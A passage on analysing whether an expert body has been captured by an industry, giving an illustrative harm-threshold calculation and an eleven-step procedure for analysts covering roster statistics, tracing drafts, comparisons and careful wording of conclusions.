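Suppose missed capture does 10 units of harm. Requiring members to publish their employers might do one unit of harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it is justified when the probability of capture exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or 9 per cent. Barring company staff from chairing groups might do 30 units of harm through lost expertise, so its threshold is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 per cent. A skewed roster that raises the probability of capture to 13 per cent would then justify requiring disclosure, but not barring staff from chairing. These numbers are invented, and the real harms are hard to estimate, but a body's critics and defenders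 could at least debate them openly.

### A procedure for analysts

1. Write down the allegation before collecting data. Name the interest, the step it controls (proposing, selecting, drafting, chairing or funding), the part of the mandate that suffers, and the finding that would count against the allegation.
2. Choose the unit, the period, the coding rules and at least two baselines, and publish these choices. Separate recent appointments from old ones.
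3. Clean the roster and have a second person code a sample of it independently. Calculate bounds for people whose affiliation is unknown, and do not drop them.
4. Calculate the share, the representation ratio and the Herfindahl index by employer. Run a permutation test that follows the body's actual selection rules, and correct for every test tried.
5. Check whether the test could have found anything. If industry supplies most of the members, test the membership itself against an outside baseline.
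6. List the requests that each side made, including the losing side's, and code them against successive drafts. Use a coder who does not know who asked for what. If a program scores the texts, test it first on submissions left out of its design.
7. Set aside the changes that several sides wanted. Trace the remaining ones through letters, meetings and interviews, and ask rivals of the suspected group as well as its allies.
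8. Look for a comparison body, a dated rule change, a change of chair or a random assignment. Check whether the trend began before the supposed cause.
9. Search outside the body for missing issues, for people who left, and for the same topic in other forums.
10. Send the findings to the body and to the accused before publication. They may argue for a different baseline, as Hazelwood did, or produce a record that the analyst did not have.
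11. Use the word that the evidence supports. A surprising roster justifies "over-represented". Requests that succeeded and had no other plausible cause justify "influential". "Captured" requires influence that lasted, and that worked against the mandate named in the first step.
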